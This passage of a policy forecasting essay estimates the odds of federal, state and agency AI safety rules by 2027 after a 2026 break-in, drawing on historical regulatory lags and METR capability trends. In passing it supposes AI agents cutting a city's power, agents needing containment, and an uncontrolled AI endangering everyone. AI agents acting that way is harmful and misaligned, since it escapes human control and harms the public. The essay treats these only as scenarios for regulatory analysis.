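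Lobbying is a weaker reason to expect delay, because industries also lobbied in many of the historical cases. In 2024 the technology industry fought California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. More than 140 start-ups signed a letter against it, and after pressure from companies and trade associations, legislators removed a clause that would have covered cheaper models of similar ability. Governor Newsom vetoed the amended bill. AI companies are richer than any industry in the historical table, but money wasn't always the reason a rule failed. Supplement makers won in 1994 largely because their customers wrote to Congress.

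### Reasons to expect faster rules

The most advanced AI models come from very few companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require twice-yearly audits of just four developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The food tracing rule, by contrast, covers hundreds of thousands of businesses. Carpenter thinks approval regulation is more feasible with fewer producers. This advantage would shrink if cheap methods let many smaller groups produce models of similar ability.

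A small industry can also agree on what it wants. The draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, which gives developers the same reason drug companies had in 1982 to accept a federal rule. But the freeze also drew opposition. Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though a Democrat, Lori Trahan, had helped Republican Jay Obernolte write it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Overriding state laws can therefore win industry support for a federal rule but lose the votes needed to pass it.

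Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require developers to report incidents and accept outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the historical cases, laws came faster when bills were already pending, but the medical device bill shows that laws are often delayed by something other than drafting. The pending AI bills therefore justify estimating only a modestly shorter lag.

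States and the EU can regulate AI separately from the federal government. Suppose five governments each had a 10% chance of binding AI companies within a year of an incident. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real governments copy each other and respond to the same news, so the true figure would be lower. The first binding rule anywhere should still come much sooner than a federal one. The historical table doesn't give a rate for this, because it leaves out state and local law.

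Public concern about AI is high, but support for regulation predates the recent alarm. AI Now quotes researchers who cite a January 2022 poll, taken before ChatGPT, in which 52% supported advance approval for certain AI systems. No approval law followed. People can favour a rule without caring enough to change their vote over it, so public opinion alone is a poor reason to forecast a shorter lag.

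### Are these the wrong cases?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe reject the comparison with past regulation. They argue that bad drugs rarely threatened the senators who voted on drug laws, so politicians could wait for victims before acting. An AI system outside human control could kill everyone, including politicians, perhaps without a smaller disaster first. On this view, leaders who understood the danger would treat AI as they treat the threat of war. The precedent cited most often is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had exploded one.

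The nuclear record supports only part of this argument. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission within a year of Hiroshima, a shorter lag than for most of the statutes in the historical table. But governments that understood the bomb early responded by building it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons but could not agree on how. Although their leaders' own lives were at risk, the two countries did not sign their first treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima and ten months after the near miss of the Cuban missile crisis.

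The argument also depends on politicians acting on reasoning about an event that hasn't happened, and most people find a real one more persuasive. The Senate talks of September 2026 are evidence for both sides. A warning of human extinction may have done more to start them than the break-in did, but the talks soon stalled.

The critics are right that rules can come without a disaster, as the EU's AI Act did, so anyone forecasting AI regulation from all causes needs a separate estimate for such rules. That estimate isn't needed to forecast how long a rule takes after an incident.

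Some campaigners for AI safety hope that a moderate disaster will frighten the public into supporting strict rules. Besides being callous, this hope is open to the objection that an event persuades only people who are already prepared to see it as a warning. Suppose AI agents cut the power to a large city. Early reports might blame a storm or a faulty update, and the utility's lawyers might prefer either explanation to the true one. By the time investigators had traced the outage to the agents from the logs, many people would already believe another explanation.

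History mostly supports this objection, as the elixir campaign and the state gun laws after mass shootings suggest. But preparation and sudden events can work together, as they did when ChatGPT's release led European legislators to expand a bill already in progress. Engineers can also learn from accidents whatever the public thinks, as they did from the 737 MAX wreckage. In practice, a forecaster can lower the estimated chance of a rule when experts publicly disagree about what an incident means.

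### How much AI changes during the lag

Tylenol capsules changed little between the start of the poisonings and the date the packaging rule took effect, but AI models change much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The table divides some historical lags by that doubling time, assuming the trend continues.

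| Lag | Where it comes from | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 days | Tylenol packaging rule | 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| 257 days | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 2.3 | 5 times |
| 18 months | Take It Down Act | 5 | 32 times |
| 31 months | Median of the 25 historical incidents | 8.6 | about 390 times |
| 42 months | Meat inspection rule after Jack in the Box | 11.7 | about 3,250 times |

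A rule issued 37 days after an incident would apply to much the same AI systems that caused it, but after 42 months the systems would be very different. The 3,250-fold growth in the last row shouldn't be taken literally, though. METR puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, and 3,250 times that is about 88,000 hours, or more than 40 years of one person's full-time work, which is too long a task to test a model on. But even if progress ran at half the speed, time horizons would grow almost 60-fold over 42 months.

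The doubling time looks fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still shorten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a separate METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

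Five doublings of the time horizon don't represent a fixed gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Benchmarks may also overstate what models do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of task length based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap has been growing. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of automated offices, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need an 80% success rate.

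SB 1047 shows how a law can become outdated even when legislators write it in advance. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. In 2024 the two thresholds covered roughly the same models. But *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note on the bill, cites a projection that the cost of training at that scale would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but it could not have lowered the cost threshold. Later models as powerful as those that worried legislators in 2024 could therefore have escaped the law, though the newest and largest models would probably still have cost enough to be covered.

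Laws had trouble keeping up with technology before computers. The note lists the Steamboat Acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871 among the regulations that failed to prevent the harm they targeted.

Some kinds of rules last longer than others. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically once the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. A duty on the company can outlast any particular model. Similarly, meat plants have to reassess their safety plans when a new hazard appears. A statute that gives an agency broad powers can last longer still, as when the FDA used its 1962 powers on a kind of poisoning that Congress had not had in mind.

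Compliance delays add to the problem. At METR's current rate, the 18-month wait in the draft SAFE AI Act would allow five more doublings after the president signed it.

### Which harms the rates fit

The historical rates need little adjustment for consumer harms with identifiable victims. The Take It Down Act took about as long as a typical historical statute. Most of the reasons to expect slower AI rules hardly apply to these harms, because a rule on deepfakes or children's chatbots doesn't need to define a frontier model and doesn't threaten the US position in the race with China. State laws are likely to come sooner than federal ones. The main exception is harms whose cause the company disputes, for which the pelvic mesh case is a better guide than the Tylenol case.

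Large-scale misuse is different because legislators can blame the criminal. After the Tylenol poisonings, Congress only made tampering a federal crime, and it was the FDA that required drug companies to use tamper-resistant packaging. No federal agency has similar power over AI developers, so a serious misuse incident could lead to longer prison sentences and no binding rule for the companies. A forecaster should lower the probability that a rule ever comes, but keep roughly the same estimate of how long it would take if it did.

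Loss of control is the hardest kind of AI incident to compare with past cases. The closest are probably the 737 MAX and the nuclear accidents, in which operators lost control of a complex machine. But aircraft and reactors already had regulators with the power to shut them down. All the reasons for delay apply fully here, including the missing agency, the undefined product and the rivalry with China. The strongest reasons for speed also apply, because only a few companies could be responsible and politicians might fear for their own lives. Leaders might act within months if they felt personally threatened and might never act if they didn't, so the forecast should give more weight to both extremes and less to a lag of two or three years.

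## What forecast do the rates give for a law after the Hugging Face break-in?

A federal law that imposes safety duties on AI developers in response to the break-in has about a 14% chance of passing by the end of 2027, with a plausible range of 5% to 25%. No such law had passed by 6 December 2026. A new state law has about a 55% chance, and a binding order from a federal agency has about a 10% chance.

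### What would count as a law

A forecast needs a resolution rule, which settles in advance what counts as Yes. This one resolves Yes if all four conditions hold by 31 December 2027:

1. A bill becomes federal law after 21 July 2026, whether the president signs it, lets it pass unsigned or vetoes it and loses.
2. The law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to do something for safety, such as testing models, accepting audits, reporting incidents or keeping a way to shut a model down. The duty must depend on how capable the model is in general, and not on a single use such as companion chatbots.
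3. A company that ignores the duty faces a penalty or an enforceable order.
4. The law's text, a committee report or a lead sponsor names the break-in as a reason for it.

Bills, guidance, company pledges, executive orders, research funding and conditions on government contracts don't count. A law that orders an agency to write rules counts, but one that only permits it to do so doesn't. The historical table uses the same rule for statutes. A law can count even if its duties start after 2027.

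The wording of a forecasting question can decide how it resolves. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* asked whether Congress would substantively regulate AI before 1 January 2026. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in 2025, but the question still resolved No. According to its background text, the Act dealt with publishing AI-generated content and didn't regulate AI systems directly.

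The fourth condition is deliberately easy to meet, because nobody can prove why Congress passed a law. Sponsors of almost any frontier AI bill in 2027 will probably mention the Hugging Face break-in, even if a later incident did more to get the votes. The historical table links the 2011 food safety law to the 2006 spinach outbreak by an equally loose standard.

### A first number from the historical table

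The two-part formula used earlier multiplies p, the chance that a law ever comes, by F(t), the share of eventual laws that have arrived by time t. Here it also has to allow for the time that has already passed without a law:

P(law by t | none by s) = p × (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − p × F(s))

The numerator is the chance that the law arrives between s and t, and the denominator is the chance that no law has arrived by s.

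From 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced the break-in, to 6 December is 4.5 months, and to the end of 2027 is 17.3 months. Two of the 11 statutes in the historical table came within 4.5 months and five within 17.3, so F(s) is 2/11 and F(t) is 5/11. With p at 50%, the forecast is:

0.5 × (5/11 − 2/11) / (1 − 0.5 × 2/11) = 15%

The same inputs would have given 23% on the day of the announcement. The forecast has dropped because two of the five fast laws, the thalidomide law and the 1906 legislation on meat, food and drugs, passed in less time than Congress has already taken.

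The table shows the result for other values of p, and for all 20 binding rules instead of the statutes alone.

| Chance that a law ever comes (p) | Using the 11 statutes | Using all 20 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 19% |
| 50% | 15% | 11% |
| 20% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

The statutes are the better match, since no agency has the power to impose these duties. The 50% value for p is mostly judgement, because the historical cases only narrow it to between 9% and 80%.

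### Adjusting for this incident

The adjustments below multiply the odds, which are the chance of Yes divided by the chance of No. A 15% chance is odds of 0.176.

| Feature | Multiplier | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Bills already drafted in both chambers | 1.5 | Partly the historical cases |
| A leading developer lobbying for federal rules | 1.3 | A few cases, mostly judgement |
| A president who prefers light regulation | 0.6 | Judgement |
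| No deaths, and a voluntary accord already in place | 0.8 | Judgement |

The adjustments multiply to 0.94, which brings the forecast to 14%. They nearly cancel out, but that isn't evidence that any of them is right.

In the historical cases, laws came much faster where a bill had been drafted, but most of those bills predated the disaster, while the main frontier AI bills came after the break-in. The AI bills will also have to be reintroduced when the new Congress meets in January. Hashim and colleagues report that the strongest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. That would be a large step for a Congress that has not yet required incident reports.

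OpenAI told congressional offices on 9 September to "act now" on safety legislation, and its policy chief wrote that the company was lobbying for mandatory national requirements, according to LaCasse. Drug companies that wanted a uniform rule got one quickly in 1982. OpenAI might still oppose the bill that reaches a vote, so the multiplier for its support is small.

The chance of a veto is harder to judge, because presidents signed every American statute in the table. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that they were already preparing many rules for the technology industry. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so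 they would need many Republican votes.

Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards a lighter law. The Cato Institute, for which Londono writes, would like that result, but the reasoning is sound. A modest law on audits or incident reports would count as Yes here, so a weak bill is the most likely way to get a Yes. The administration has also taken some steps already, with its June order on early access to models and its September accord.

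The forecast has no multiplier for the break-in's undisputed cause, because most of the 11 statutes also followed incidents with undisputed causes. It has none for competing scandals either, though there may be some. Congress spent the first week of December questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas. Thalidomide crowded out the device bill in 1962. An Nvidia investigation could crowd out AI safety in the same way, or it could make members more eager to be seen regulating the industry.

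### Which input matters most

| Input | Values tried | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a law ever comes (p) | 20% to 80% | 5% to 24% |
| Multiplier for the president's stance | 0.3 to 1 | 8% to 22% |
| Set of historical lags | All 20 rules, or the nine US statutes since 1938 | 10% to 17% |

The forecast is most sensitive to the probability that a law is ever passed, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it. The choice of which historical lags to include matters less than it appeared to from the median alone.

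With the same inputs, the chance of a law rises to 29% by the end of 2028, because three more of the 11 statutes took between 20 and 24 months. Even a law signed in December 2027 might not bind anyone until mid-2029 if it copied the SAFE draft's 18-month wait. The draft would, however, give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately.

### A state law

The state forecast covers whether any state will enact a new statute that meets the same conditions by the end of 2027. The historical table has no rate for state laws, so this forecast rests on judgement. New York took six months to act on companion chatbots and California took 12, which suggests that 17 months is long enough.

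Suppose the remaining chance is 35% for California, 20% for New York and 25% for all the other states together. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one law would be:

1 − (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.75) = 61%

States don't decide independently, so about 55% is more reasonable, with a range of 35% to 75%.

California affects the forecast most. Its legislature usually sends the governor a large batch of bills in September, well before the deadline, but a new governor with no veto record takes office in January. California, New York and Illinois have also passed frontier laws already, so their legislators may feel less need for another. A federal law overriding state rules would lower the chance, but Congress has so far struggled to pass one.

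### An agency order

To count, an agency order would have to bind at least one frontier developer to new safety duties under powers the agency already has. Of the nine agency rules and orders in the historical table, two came within 4.5 months and three within 17.3 months. Nine of the 14 agency cases, or 64%, ended in a rule or order, and using that share as p gives a forecast of 8%. A p of 30% seems fairer given that no agency regulates AI models, and it gives a forecast of 4%.

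The table has no example of the most likely route, a settlement between one company and the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC could base it on the consumer-protection law that Paul Ohm mentioned at the Senate hearing, and it would count if it required OpenAI to contain its agents. Including the chance of such a settlement raises the estimate to about 10%, with a range of 3% to 20%. A judge's order in California's lawsuit wouldn't count, because a court isn't an agency.

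The accord probably makes an order less likely for now, because officials who have just negotiated voluntary audits have a reason to wait and see whether the companies carry them out. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that set the accord's deadlines, and Stan lists Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, among its vice-chairs.

### What other forecasters expected

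Most outside forecasts date from before the break-in and ask what will happen by the end of 2026, so they need some conversion. The largest is on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions. In late July 2026, 820 forecasters there gave a 21% chance that the U.S. would enact either a federal AI safety statute or a binding executive order in 2026 (*Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*). Some of them may not yet have heard about the break-in.

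On the market site Polymarket, the chance of a 2026 law implied by the price fell from 27% on 25 April (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*) to 13% by 30 May (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*) and 9% a few days later (ClearMarket, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*). Little money was behind this large move, as traders had spent only about $99,000 in more than half a year. A law that only required incident reports might not count in this market, which is one reason for its price to be lower than the forecast here.

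Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reports that a similar market on the exchange Kalshi stood at 32% in March. But under the market's rules, a ban on exporting language models to a particular country would also count, and such a ban would put no safety duty on anybody.

In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029 (*Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). Spread evenly over those 41 months, that is about 1% a month, or 13% for the 12.8 months between now and the end of 2027, which is very close to the 14% forecast. The agreement is partly luck, since the Metaculus question covers more kinds of rule and its forecasters didn't know about the break-in.

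Forecasters have given much higher probabilities on longer-range questions. In will_aldred and Lawrence's *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, only 44 forecasters took part, and they gave an 83% chance of such a law before 2030. *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* on Manifold, where people bet with play money, listed a 49% chance of a licence requirement for frontier models by 2028 and a 16% chance of an FDA-style AI regulator by the end of 2027. These estimates are consistent only if traders expected an existing department to issue the licences or expected major changes in 2028, but it is more likely that few people had compared the two.

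### How earlier forecasts turned out

Crowds have been right to doubt that Congress would act quickly. The RAND question closed at 1%, and the Metaculus forecasters who gave 35% for 2029 put only 5% on a federal AI bill before 2026. The 2026 markets that stood near 30% in the spring also look likely to resolve No. But all these outcomes depend on the same Congress, so they aren't independent successes for the sceptics.

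Forecasts based on a promising news story have done worse. In May 2026, an apparently automated trader on Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* switched its bet from No to Yes after reports that the White House was studying an order to vet new models. The trader put the chance of a binding law or order in 2026 at 45%. The order came in June but was voluntary. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week, but their talks stalled before the end of the month.

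Senator John Kennedy, a Republican with his own kill-switch bill, was more cautious. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill would certainly be impossible before the elections and probably impossible in the session after them. No AI bill passed before the elections, and the session after them has four weeks left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three Senate AI bills that week, none with a vote scheduled.

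### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast as a fraction, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score for several questions is the average of their individual scores.

If by the end of 2027 a state has passed a qualifying law but Congress and the agencies have not acted, the three forecasts here would score as follows.

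| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | 0.14 | 0 | 0.020 |
| State law | 0.55 | 1 | 0.203 |
| Agency order | 0.10 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Average | | | 0.077 |

Forecasters get the lowest expected score, which is the best one, by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the federal chance is 14% can expect a score of 0.120 by saying so, 0.129 by saying 5%, and 0.146 by saying 30%. An average over three questions is a poor measure of skill, though, since one surprise would swamp it. RAND's 1% earned a nearly perfect 0.0001, but it was the crowd's last forecast before the question closed, when there was almost no time left for a law. A fair comparison would score everybody's forecast from the same day.

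### What should change the estimate by June 2027

If no law has passed by 6 June 2027 and nothing else has changed, the formula lowers the federal forecast from 14% to 10%. The other figures in the table are judgements, made now so that a forecaster can't quietly adjust them later.

| Evidence | Federal forecast |
|---|---|
| The White House endorses a specific bill with binding duties | 40% |
| AI agents kill people or cut off power, and nobody disputes the cause | 30% |
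| A committee approves a frontier AI bill with several Republican votes | 25% |
| Companies miss the accord's deadlines of 31 December and 31 January | 17% |
| Companies meet the deadlines and their auditors start work | 12% |
| No law by 6 June, and no other news | 10% |
| Trump threatens to veto the leading bill | 8% |

The effects in the two rows on the accord are small and could run in the opposite direction. Compliance might weaken the case for a law, as the magnet sellers' agreements weakened the case for the magnet rule. But it might also leave companies with less to lose from a law that requires what they already do.

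More bills, hearings and speeches should barely change the forecast, because the new majority has already promised plenty of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) describes a party that thinks the speed of AI development demands action. Republican co-sponsors in the Senate would be better evidence, because a bill needs Republican votes to survive both a filibuster and a veto.
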